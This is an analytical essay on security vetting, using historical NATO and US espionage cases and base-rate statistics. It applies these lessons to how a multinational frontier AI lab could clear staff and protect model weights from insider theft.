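The vetters did not necessarily overlook anything in these 134 cases, since many of the spies probably decided to spy only after they had been vetted. Others were more like Rainer Rupp, who was already working for East Germany when he joined NATO. A fellow student recruited Ana Montes for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s, and the two women travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice polygraph tests. Montes then rose to become the US Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and she reported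 to Havana for 17 years.

Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209, according to Herbig. For another 52 it was divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, and for 27 it was resentment, usually about a job. Among those who started in 1990 or later, money was the main motive for 25 and divided loyalties for 24. Investigators can look for debts and foreign ties before they grant a clearance, but a grievance against an employer usually develops afterwards.

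Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom started spying before 1980. As with the Swedish findings on drink and drugs, vetting may have helped keep this number low by denying people who are open to blackmail access to secrets.

The authorities stopped 54 of the 209 spies before they had passed anything on. Another 38 spied for less than a year, and 56 for five years or more. The share who lasted five years or more fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began in 1990 or later, a trend Herbig calls heartening.

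Some of the improvement may not be real. The data end in 2015, so someone who started spying in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and some who started in the 1990s may still be undiscovered. Marta Velazquez, the student who recruited Montes, had been working for Cuba since 1983, but the public learned of it only in 2013.

### Why are most alarms false?

Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. In October 1995 he failed a routine polygraph test. Investigators began watching him and looked into his travel and finances, and he was under arrest by November 1996. The routine test appears to have helped catch him, but judging how well it works also requires knowing how many honest officers failed it.

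The National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. This was better than the research gave reason to expect. Examiners can choose how suspicious a reading must be to count as a failure, so the council gave results for a low threshold and a high one.

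| Result | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

On the sensitive setting, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags only 16% of the innocent. Almost every alarm is still false, because there are 999 innocent people for each spy. The share of alarms that are correct is:

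(spies × hit rate) ÷ (spies × hit rate + innocent people × false-alarm rate)

With the council's figures, the test flags 8 spies and 1,598 other people, so about 0.5% of those flagged are spies. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When a test looks for something rare, most of its positive results are false, even if the test is fairly good.

Under the strict setting, nearly all the innocent people pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. Passing only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 before the test to about one in 1,245.

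The assumed rate of ten spies in 10,000 is probably too high. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that about 948,000 industry employees are enrolled in the American system of continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies nearly four million people. If one in 1,000 were a spy, there would be almost 4,000 spies among them. Herbig's database lists 209 from nearly seventy years. Many spies are never caught, and not everyone enrolled can see secrets, but the true rate is very likely lower than one in 1,000. If it were one in 10,000, only about one alarm in 2,000 on the sensitive setting would be correct.

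Real polygraph screening is also likely to be less accurate than assumed in the example. The council drew on 57 studies, most of them weaker than it wanted, and all of them tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening questions can be less clear than a question about whether someone took a particular file yesterday. If an examiner asks whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, an honest employee may worry about a careless remark from years ago. A trained spy may also be able to control the bodily reactions the machine measures, which is presumably why Cuba gave Montes practice tests.

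The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, but it saw some value in the test as a deterrent and as a way to draw out confessions. Both effects depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. If security officials believe it too, they may relax other precautions.

The same arithmetic applies to the warning signs in a background check. Suppose half of all spies have serious debts, compared with 5% of everyone else. If ten of 10,000 employees are spies, a rule against debt would exclude five spies and about 500 people who are not spies. A government might accept that for a few dozen posts with access to nuclear plans, but it could not staff an army that way. This is a good reason for NATO's criteria to leave room for judgement instead of making debt an automatic bar.

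Doctors often deal with the problem by following a cheap first test with a more accurate one. The council found no more accurate test to follow the polygraph. It advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, as the Americans did with Nicholson. Even so, at the sensitive setting, agencies would have to carry out about 1,600 investigations to find eight spies.

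### How did investigators find the spies in NATO?

The table sorts some of the best-known NATO cases by what exposed the person.

| What exposed them | People |
|---|---|
| A defector | Georges Pâques |
| Captured files | Rainer Rupp |
| A tip | Herman Simm (probably) |
| Staff who noticed odd behaviour | The Canadian intern at Mons (suspect) |
| A sting | Frederico Carvalhão Gil, Brandon Tyner (suspect) |
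| Surveillance | Walter Biot, Thomas H. |
| Routine re-vetting | Nobody known |
| Unclear | Hugh Hambleton, Nahit Imre (suspect), Deniss Metsavas |

Some of these entries give more detail about how a case ended than about how it began. For example, police filmed Biot photographing documents in his office, but something must have made them suspicious enough to install a camera. It could have been a foreign tip, a colleague's report or even an entry in his personnel file.

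Many of the decisive clues came from a defector, captured files or contact with Russian officials. Watching the foreign intelligence service that runs a spy seems to be a better way to catch one who already has a clearance than re-examining the spy's past. Simm, for example, passed several checks while he was working for Russia.

Herbig found a similar pattern in a larger sample. She counted 258 mentions of how the authorities detected the 209 Americans, and about 60% referred to surveillance or a tip. She grouped suspicious polygraph results with captured documents, searches and other methods. But she warns that officials often withhold or disguise these details to protect their sources.

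### Why can't these cases give a detection rate?

The table includes only people who got into NATO and later came under suspicion, so its empty row does not show that vetting never catches anyone.

Suppose that 100 people would be willing to spy on NATO. Vetting deters 40 of them from applying, and officials refuse clearances to another 30. The remaining 30 get in, and defectors and tips later expose ten of them. The table would include those ten spies but none of the 70 people vetting had stopped.

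The table would look the same if only 30 people were willing to spy, vetting stopped none of them, and defectors and tips again exposed ten.

The people missing from the record of espionage cases are hard to count. Someone whom vetting deters never fills in a form. An applicant refused over debts or a lie on the questionnaire usually doesn't stand trial, and even the vetters may never learn that the applicant meant to spy. A government that suspects an employee can move them to another job without saying why. Spies whom nobody has caught are missing too, and counting them would lower the success rate of every detection method.

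The case of Edward Buchanan shows how easily a vetting success could go unrecorded. In 1985, as an Air Force trainee, he offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union. He had no secrets yet, but planned to start spying once his top-secret clearance came through. Air Force investigators caught him in a sting. If a vetter had first refused him the clearance for an unrelated reason, he might have given up, and nobody would have counted him as a spy stopped by vetting.

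The cases show that vetting can miss people who are already spying, sometimes more than once, but not how many spies it keeps out.

### Does continuous vetting do better?

The United States has tried to close the long gap between checks with continuous vetting, which automatically searches official records. The Performance Accountability Council reported that 78% of the vetted federal workforce was enrolled by mid-2026. That workforce includes many people with no access to secrets, and people in national security posts were enrolled first.

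The main advantage is speed. The agency that runs the service estimates that it identifies problem behaviour an average of three years earlier in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones (both figures are from the council's report on late 2025). The agency is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible, because a computer can report an official's arrest within days, while the next scheduled review might be years away. In a GAO survey, federal agencies named this access to current information as the main benefit of the vetting reform.

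In late 2025 the system produced about 1.13 new alerts that needed action per 100 people enrolled each quarter, which would be more than 40,000 a quarter for nearly four million people. Herbig's database averages about three spies a year. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, nearly all the alerts would concern something other than spying. They may still be useful, because a drink-driving arrest or a bankruptcy can matter to an employer for other reasons.

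The council's reports from late 2025 and mid-2026 don't give a number of spies caught this way, so the alerts are better evidence that the system is active than that it catches spies. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article by Jones on a recruitment site for people with clearances, cites GAO figures that show alerts rising from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to over 100,000 in mid-2025. Jones estimates from an official chart with no figures on its bars that the number had fallen to roughly 50,000 by late 2025. People's conduct is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, so the swings probably have more to do with how the system works or how it counts alerts.

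Executive Gov reports that contractors complain unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs, and that the vetting agency has had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. In a GAO survey described in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, 35% of contractors had difficulty getting information after an alert about an employee, and 45% said the wider reform had made no difference to their ability to manage risks when hiring.

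The Performance Accountability Council rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" in mid-2026 because improvements to continuous vetting were late. National security staff are enrolled in an intermediate version, and the council expects to move them to the full version in fiscal year 2028.

An alert also does little good if managers leave the person in place. In September 2026 an inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security disputed the finding and said it was wrong to suggest that the employees had held national security posts for years without appropriate vetting.

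A more basic problem is that some spying leaves no official record. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba with his wife for about 30 years, memorised information at work or took notes home. The couple took no payment, so vetters had no unexplained income to find.

A scheduled reinvestigation might have missed them too, but it could give an investigator a reason to talk to colleagues and neighbours. The United States has largely ended these reviews, so investigators may now interview fewer people unless an alert prompts them to. Tips were among the most common ways the authorities detected the spies in Herbig's study, so an automatic system still depends on colleagues who are willing to report what they see.

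## What would NATO-style vetting guarantee in a multinational AI lab?

Several governments and researchers want states to share a laboratory for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Such a lab would employ people from many countries, and each country would know most about its own citizens. The lab could therefore copy NATO by having each member state clear its own nationals and the others accept the result.

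### The proposals

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab, with the European Commission. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, according to a press release from the French president's office (*Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on public AI chips. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

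All seven founders belong to NATO, so their governments already accept one another's clearances for the alliance's secrets. EFAI may have fewer secrets to protect, because its founders want it to practise open science. If they publish its models too, a spy would have little reason to steal them.

Other proposals assume that the lab will keep its best work to itself. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls on mid-sized "bridge powers" to pool their researchers, data and computers, since the United States then controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the EU 5%. It suggests a few core facilities and rules for sharing industrial secrets, and would let countries take part to different degrees, depending partly on national security risks. It does not propose rules for vetting staff.

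Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more specific about security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and names nine founding states. Five are in NATO, and the others are Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Forethought concedes that more participants could make secrets harder to protect, but it offers no scheme for vetting staff either.

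*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes putting the United States in charge of personnel security in a partnership of allied governments and companies. This would depart sharply from NATO practice, since even the alliance's nuclear agreement leaves each government to clear its own officers.

*Building CERN for AI*, a paper by the European think tank CFG, suggests starting with EU states, associated states, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership tiers could then protect sensitive technology as more countries join. However, the tiers would apply to countries rather than individuals, so they would not stop a spy from a top-tier country.

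### Why are model weights harder to protect than documents?

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In its 2024 report on protecting weights, the American research organisation RAND called them an AI developer's "crown jewels", because a thief who has them can use the model almost without restriction. A spy in an AI lab might therefore need to succeed only once, whereas each document that Rainer Rupp borrowed from NATO gave East Germany only partial information.

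A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. A transfer of that size should be easier to notice than film hidden in a beer can, but only if someone is watching for it.

A lab cannot change a stolen copy of its model the way NATO can change a war plan after a spy has betrayed it. The lab can train a better model, and the stolen copy may lose much of its commercial value within months. But any ability the copy has to help someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon will remain.

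The need-to-know rule would also be harder to apply. A NATO officer who plans hospital supplies does not need a report on radars, but a researcher investigating why a training run failed may need the code, data, test results and weights. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although he expected developers to confine them to data centres.

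Researchers also carry valuable knowledge in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, and recommends dividing this knowledge into compartments open only to certain people. RAND notes that a developer can gather its weights in one protected place, but that its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. Vetting therefore matters more for know-how than for weights, because guards and access logs can't stop an employee from remembering an idea.

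Protecting that know-how against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and intensive vetting, which RAND considers major trade-offs. These measures would be especially awkward for a multinational lab, because its founders would have brought their researchers together to exchange ideas.

### How secure are today's leading developers?

Many of these proposals use the SL1 to SL5 security scale, which comes from RAND's 2024 report. According to the speaker in *Security*, SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 is meant to stop insiders and more advanced criminal groups, and SL5 is for a developer that a state has made its top target. The report also identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

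In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* placed the leading companies below SL3. This is an outsider's estimate, because the companies do not publish their level, and they may have improved since. If the estimate was right, a lab that copied the industry's 2025 practices could not have counted on stopping a dishonest employee and would have depended heavily on not hiring one.

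*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that reaching the top of the scale, security against the most capable states, could take many years. The members of a joint lab would also want to confirm for themselves that its weights were safe from insiders, which is harder than trusting the lab's word. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help.

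Proposals for American developers give staff more attention than most of the joint-lab plans do. The Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five parts of a national programme. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) advises companies to repeat background checks periodically and whenever an employee's access changes significantly.

### Who would clear the researchers?

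NATO's system works best when a person's own government is a member, but AI developers recruit much more widely. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China. International students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates at American universities over the last decade, according to the National Security Policy Center (2026).

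The companies are still hiring foreign workers. In the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, Anthropic had 59 certified applications for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers to the United States, up from 10 a year earlier. OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63, according to Business Today (2026).

None of these figures measures the share of researchers who are citizens of countries outside NATO. Someone born in China may now be a Canadian citizen, and a German student in California counts as international. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning came from, or worked in, countries other than the United States and China. That group includes many people from NATO states, and also Indians, Japanese and others whose governments could not issue a NATO clearance.

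Suppose an Indian citizen with a doctorate from Toronto applies to a joint lab in Paris. India is not a member, so her home state cannot vouch for her. Canada has records of her student years and France has almost none. NATO's exception for outsiders would not help, because it covers only people who serve in a member's government or armed forces. The lab could turn her away, or one of its members could clear her on an incomplete file. If the lab turned away everyone like her, it would lose many of the people it needs to compete.

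On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US nationals. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the order applied to Anthropic's own employees, many of whom are foreign. According to a New York Times report cited by DW, it could have shut out staff in Canada and Britain, which are both members of NATO and the Five Eyes.

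Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm also warned that letting a foreign employee use a controlled model can count as an export. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

The order lasted less than three weeks, and it concerned a private company, not an international body. But a joint lab on American soil would need a legal guarantee against a similar order. Otherwise the US government could cut off access overnight for a researcher with a valid British or Canadian clearance.

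### How likely is it that the lab would employ a spy?

If each cleared employee has the same chance *r* of being a foreign agent, and the cases are independent, the chance that a staff of *n* includes at least one agent is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The rates in the table are invented.

| Staff and share who are agents | Average number of agents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people, 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
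| 2,000 people, 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 400 people, 1 in 1,000, plus 100 from a weaker state, 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 500 people, 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

With one agent per 1,000 people, a lab of 500 would probably have no spy, but a lab of 2,000 would very likely have at least one. A single state with poor vetting can raise the risk nearly as much as quadrupling the staff. In the third row, such a state supplies a fifth of the employees and about 70% of the expected agents.

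Turnover raises the risk. If the lab of 500 replaces 100 people a year, 1,000 people will have worked there after five years. At a rate of one agent per 1,000 people, the chance that at least one of them was an agent is about 63%.

The true rate among everyone with a clearance is probably lower, as Herbig's count of American spies suggests. But a frontier lab would be among the most attractive targets in the world, and foreign intelligence services would steer their best candidates there. An agent on the staff would not always steal anything, since the agent might work in the canteen or never get access to the model weights.

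The calculation also assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. That assumption fails if the office that issues the clearances is compromised, because the compromise then affects everyone it has cleared.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weaker state's clearance office secretly works for a hostile service. If it does, ten of the state's 100 employees are agents, and if it doesn't, none are. On average, one in 100 is still an agent. Compared with a lab where the cases are independent, the chance of having any spy falls from 75% to about 40%, but the chance of having ten agents from the same state, who can cover for one another, rises from less than one in a million to one in ten.

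A lab that catches one agent therefore has to find out how the agent got a clearance. The lab may have lost only one employee if the agent deceived an honest vetting office, but if the office helped, the lab has to doubt every clearance that office has issued.

### Four ways the vetting could fail

NATO-style vetting could miss people who, like Rupp, were already agents when they applied. Suppose a foreign service recruits a doctoral student at 24, and she joins the lab at 31. Her government checks her records and finds good grades, a respectable employer and no debts, but the evidence against her is in another country's files. Frequent foreign travel would not look odd, because AI researchers go to conferences and write papers with colleagues abroad. A top-secret check would cover the year she was recruited, but it would help only if her recruitment had left a trace.

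The damage could happen faster than it did at NATO. Rupp had to keep borrowing files for years, which gave his colleagues many chances to notice him. The researcher could work honestly until the lab finished its best model and then copy it in an afternoon.

If the head of one member's clearance office were a spy, as Herman Simm was in Estonia, the lab would keep receiving valid confirmation forms. The spy might be able to clear other agents, and could tell his handlers about honest applicants' weaknesses. That information would be especially useful for recruiting agents in a field where a few hundred people do much of the important work.

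Each member state would have one such office, and the lab would control none of them. Each new member would bring in researchers, but also another office whose honesty the other members would have to take on trust.

A loyal researcher can pass every check and later decide to hand over secrets, much as Thomas H. did when he took German military files to a Russian consulate. He might need money, resent his managers, or come to believe that the lab is dangerous or that a few rich countries have no right to keep its work from everyone else.

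Staff who leak out of conviction could be a bigger problem in an AI lab than in a ministry. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers who object to powerful and unaccountable AI companies, and such people may well be exceptionally committed to a responsible public project. If they decide that the project has betrayed its purpose, most would probably protest or resign. But someone with access to the model weights could post them on the internet without meeting a foreign intelligence officer, so counterintelligence services would not detect the leak by watching embassies, where they have caught others who volunteered secrets.

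**The untrustworthy government.** A member state's leaders might order one of their nationals to copy the model. The employee could be honest, patriotic and correctly cleared, and refusing might even be illegal at home. Vetting would not prevent this, because it checks whether the employee's government can trust them, and here that government is giving the order.

NATO allies that distrusted Portugal and Hungary quietly sent them less information or met without them. A multinational AI lab would find it difficult to exclude a distrusted state in these ways if that state's citizens were training the model. It would be even harder if the data centre were in that state, because the state's police could enter it.

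The most likely offender is not necessarily the weakest member. Forethought proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes and half of the computing power, but it worries that the US government might seize the data centres after the project has built AGI. Its plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders is partly a defence against this. This would protect a stored copy better than a model in daily use, because researchers and computers normally need the decrypted weights to work with the model.

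### What would vetting still deliver?

Even with these weaknesses, vetting would make a lab safer. An applicant who is already an agent would have to lie on the questionnaire and risk someone checking the answers, so some would not apply. A foreign service could still send people with clean records, but they take longer to find or prepare than people whose past nobody will examine. Nobody can say how many agents vetting would deter, for the same reasons that nobody can calculate a detection rate for NATO.

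Vetting would also exclude some obvious risks, because it can expose a false identity, a hidden second employer, a fraud finding or large debts to a company with ties to a foreign government. Ordinary recruiters may miss these because they cannot search police and security-service records. Vetting would be most useful for new staff with little reputation in the field, such as system administrators, who may have broader access to the lab's computers than its famous scientists.

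A clearance would also give employees a clear duty of secrecy, if the founders wrote one into law. NATO's security agreement protects NATO's information, so it would not automatically cover a separate lab's weights, even if every country in the lab were also in NATO. EFAI's seven founders, for example, could sign one treaty that made stealing the weights a crime in all seven countries, or 21 bilateral agreements. Without either, a lab might have little more than an employment contract to enforce against someone who had already fled.

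Finally, vetting would make a particular state responsible for each employee. If a Dutch researcher began copying files she did not need, the lab would know which government to call. The Netherlands could withdraw her clearance, investigate her finances and perhaps prosecute her, and the other members could demand an explanation if it did nothing. One of the members would first have to volunteer to take responsibility for the Indian researcher in Paris, and accept the embarrassment if she turned out to be a spy.

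## What could a joint AI lab do differently from NATO?

The founders of a joint lab could agree on who vets whom before the lab has any secrets. They have five main options, which they could combine.

| Option | Nearest existing example | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the home state clears its nationals | NATO | Files stay at home, so states agree easily | The lab relies on every member's honesty |
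| The host state checks them too | EU rules on police records | Finds trouble outside the home state | The host gains influence over other members' staff |
| A central body reads national files | None, though EU institutions can ask questions | One standard for everyone | A single office for spies to target |
| Any member may object to an appointment | Diplomatic accreditation | A state can act on a secret it cannot share | Objections for political reasons |
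| Only certain nationals may hold some posts | "Australian Eyes Only" documents | Easy to apply | Excludes loyal people and misses home-grown spies |

### Home-state clearance with a second lock

The lab could rely on home states to investigate its staff but issue the final permission itself, as EU institutions do. This would give it more power than a NATO agency has.

Suppose a Spanish official at the European Commission needs to read secret papers. Under *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015), the Commission sends her completed questionnaire to the Spanish authorities, who investigate and report their overall assessment. If they know nothing against her, the Commission may authorise her for up to five years. If they have doubts, she can ask the Commission to hear her, and the Commission can ask Spain for an explanation, which Spain gives only as far as its own law allows. If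 Spain confirms its assessment, she cannot have access.

Spain can therefore keep her out, but it needs the Commission's agreement to let her in. Under the rules of the Council of the European Union (2013), the secretariat of the Council, where member governments meet, can also suspend an employee's access or withdraw the authorisation when it learns of a security risk. A NATO agency can stop giving someone classified work, but their clearance remains valid until the home state acts.

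The Commission's rules are also stricter on late renewals. The Commission can extend an authorisation by up to 12 months while it waits for the home state, but after that it must move the person to other duties. NATO bodies can keep renewing such an exception every six months.

Another weakness of both systems is that a government learns from a vetting request which of its citizens is about to see secrets. The Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi argues that these requests inadvertently pointed out targets to Hungarian intelligence, according to Modern Ghana's *EU to investigate Hungarian spy ring that targeted Brussels institutions*. A Hungarian official at the Commission told VSquare that he had rejected a recruitment attempt and that other countries tried similar things. VSquare did not know how many Hungarians had accepted.

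The Commission investigated the allegations and said in May 2026 that "no serious security breach could be identified", according to Agence Europe's *Allegations of internal spying by Hungary* (2026). The Commission could not establish whether any individual was responsible. Its finding is only mildly reassuring, because it had limited means to investigate and anyone who had agreed to spy would have had strong reason to keep quiet.

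A lab could reveal less by requesting the same clearance for all its staff, from cooks to the chief scientist. A government would then learn that its citizen worked there, but not whether she could access the model weights. This would require hundreds of extra investigations.

### A check by the host state

NATO's minimum rules suggest asking other countries about a candidate's time there but do not require it for a first clearance. Under the EU Council's firmer rules, investigators must check police records wherever the candidate has lived or worked, and national authorities must seek help from the state where the candidate lives, even if it is outside the EU.

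A joint lab in Paris could go further and have France check everyone the lab employs. This would help most with people who have lived in France for years. The EU rules also let national authorities investigate foreigners if national law permits, so France could take responsibility for vetting an Indian researcher whose own government is not a member.

NATO's security policy makes the host state responsible for overseeing a multinational body outside the alliance's command structure, unless the members agree otherwise. If the lab's founders don't specify who oversees it, they may end up with much the same arrangement, because the local police and courts will be the host's.

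The host might use security as a pretext. For example, France could reject a talented Dutch manager because it wanted a French one, and the Netherlands would struggle to prove it. The founders could reduce this risk by having the host report its findings to the lab and the home state, without giving the host the final decision.

### A central vetting body

A central vetting body could apply one standard to everyone. It might also notice when applicants from different countries name the same suspicious referee, which separate national offices would probably miss.

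The EU has not gone this far, although its members share a legislature and a court. Its officials are still discussing how much to cooperate on vetting. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026) lists an exchange of views on the subject for the security committee's March 2026 meeting, along with a revised draft of personnel rules for all EU bodies. The Council is also replacing its 2013 security rules. The committee had endorsed the new text by late November 2025, but the public version of the Council's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025) omits that text.

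A central vetting office would also be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. A spy there could learn the weaknesses of researchers from every member state, whereas Herman Simm could see those of his colleagues in one ministry. The founders could limit the damage by having examiners read files in the national capitals and take away only their conclusions. Each examiner would then see fewer files, but states would still have to let foreigners read them.

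### A right to object

Suppose Poland learns from an agent in Moscow that a candidate from another member state works for Russia. Poland may endanger the agent if it explains how it knows, but the lab may hire a spy if Poland says nothing. A right to object to candidates without giving reasons would solve this problem.

NATO can reject diplomats without proving anything in court, as it did when it refused accreditation to three Russian officials in 2018. Rejecting an ally's citizen is more awkward. Nobody formally challenged Sándor Laborc's chairmanship of a NATO intelligence committee in 2008, although his KGB training alarmed several diplomats. A right to object would be more useful if members could use it confidentially.

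The right to object to another state's candidates would also be easy to abuse. In a lab with seven members, suppose each of the other six objects to 2% of a state's candidates for bad reasons, independently of one another. About 11% of good candidates would miss out on the job. To limit this, a panel of members could review objections in private, and the founders could restrict the right to the most important posts.

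### Nationality limits

Australia marks some documents AUSTEO, for "Australian Eyes Only", and only its citizens may see them. The agency that produced a document can reconsider the marking or remove the sensitive parts so that a foreigner can read the rest, according to *Security Clearances for Non Australian Citizens* (2024), a fact sheet from AGSVA, the country's vetting agency. The EU Council similarly limits emergency access to top-secret papers to EU nationals.

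A lab could let only citizens of the founding states control its weights. The founders could then hold a government responsible for each person, and foreign states would have fewer chances to pressure staff through their passports or relatives.

However, Georges Pâques, Rainer Rupp, Simm and Walter Biot were all citizens of the states that trusted them, so a nationality limit would not have excluded them. Such a limit is reasonable as an extra condition for a few posts, but it is a poor substitute for monitoring what staff do.

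### Why cleared staff still can't move freely within AUKUS

AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, is a warning against leaving clearances until later, even among close allies. The three governments, which already belonged to the Five Eyes, announced it in 2021 to build nuclear-powered submarines and develop advanced technologies.

Five years later, the House of Commons Defence Committee still listed clearances among the barriers to moving staff between the three countries. It asked the British government to produce a plan within six months for recognising partners' clearances or keeping them continuous, according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), a summary of the committee's findings. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald had complained that experts can lose their clearance while helping an AUKUS partner. They have to reapply when they return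 and cannot do useful work in the meantime.

In February 2026 Australian and British ministers agreed to speed up work on the problem, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia-UK Defence Industry Dialogue* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) records that the minister Dan Jarvis was asked on 29 May what progress he had made, and replied on 8 June that the government would respond to the committee in due course. Britain cannot settle the matter alone, because many of the decisions would ultimately rest with the United States, as one witness told the UK Parliament.

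Recognising another country's clearance can still require a lot of paperwork. Australia can accept a Five Eyes clearance, but a foreigner's sponsor must first obtain a waiver of the citizenship requirement. The waiver requires an exceptional business case, a risk assessment and approval from a senior official. It covers one job, and the sponsor must review it every year. Defence visitors can use a simpler route that lasts up to 12 months.

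These precautions make sense for an occasional foreign specialist, but they would be burdensome in a lab where most of the staff come from outside the host country. The founders would do better to write automatic recognition of clearances into the treaty and require each home state to keep its researchers' clearances valid while they are away.

### Fewer people with access to the weights

A security clearance is a judgement about a person, and it can be wrong or go out of date. Limiting access to the model weights still works in those cases, because someone who cannot reach the weights cannot copy them, whether the motive is money, blackmail, idealism or an order from their home government.

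Suppose 20 of the lab's 500 employees can reach the weights in usable form. If one person in 1,000 is a foreign agent, the chance that the group of 20 includes one is about 2%, compared with 39% for the whole staff. If nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval, a theft needs two agents, and the chance that the group includes two is about one in 5,000.

That last figure assumes that the agents are unconnected. A corrupt clearance office could clear both, so the two people should come from different member states. Estonia left one official, Simm, in charge of its access list, and the lab should avoid doing the same.

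The other 480 employees could still use the model through a system that answers their requests without giving them the file. Some research would be slower, because a scientist investigating a fault might have to wait for a colleague with more access. Limiting access also wouldn't protect ideas that researchers remember, or stop the host state's police from entering the building.

Searches at the door would help too, and the EU Council's rules allow them on both entry and exit.

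### What the founding agreement would have to settle

The lab's head of security should be able to suspend anyone's access at once, without asking the home state, because a thief could copy a model in an afternoon. The home state could then have perhaps 30 days to decide on the clearance. Lab staff should have the same rights as EU staff, who can ask their institution to hear them and can appeal against its decision. A deputy from another member state should be able to suspend the head of security.

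The founders would also need to decide which state prosecutes. Britain and the United States had an agreement on troops to guide them in deciding who would try Brandon Tyner, but most of the lab's staff would be civilians. The host state is the natural choice, since the suspect and the evidence will usually be there. If the suspect flees home, the home state should have to hand them over or try them. Any immunity for staff would need an exception for stealing model weights.

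States will resist disclosing much about a citizen they have doubts about. A workable minimum would be the date of the last investigation, every nationality the person holds, and whether the investigators had serious doubts and of what general kind. NATO's confirmation form includes much less. A home state that is secretly investigating a suspect may want the suspect to stay at work so that it can find the handler. The agreement could let the state tell only the lab's head of security, who could quietly keep the suspect away from the model weights.

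The EU Council's rules require leaks to be investigated by people not immediately concerned with them. The lab should extend this principle to the clearance offices, so that no office investigates its own mistake alone.

Finally, the agreement should include a procedure for dealing with a member government that loses the others' trust, which NATO's treaty lacks. The lab's founders could let two-thirds of the other members suspend a state for six months at a time. During a suspension, the lab would accept no new clearances from that state and would move the state's nationals to work without access to the model weights unless another member vetted them again. The suspension would lapse unless the members renewed it, so the state would not remain suspended indefinitely by default.

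A lower threshold would make the clause easier to use but also to misuse. Whatever the threshold, the clause would work poorly against the host state, which could seize the computers before anyone voted. To guard against that, the founders would need a safeguard such as the divided, encrypted copy that Forethought proposes.

### Would stricter vetting drive researchers away?

Slow hiring is the most predictable drawback. Clearances often take months, and in October 2025 Members of Parliament asked submarine firms how delays affected their workforce, according to Beyond the Vote (2025). Visas can add to the wait. The Strategist's *An AUKUS visa could ease submarine skills shortages* puts the delay for one Australian skilled-worker visa at up to seven months. A researcher with an offer from a private company may not wait that long.

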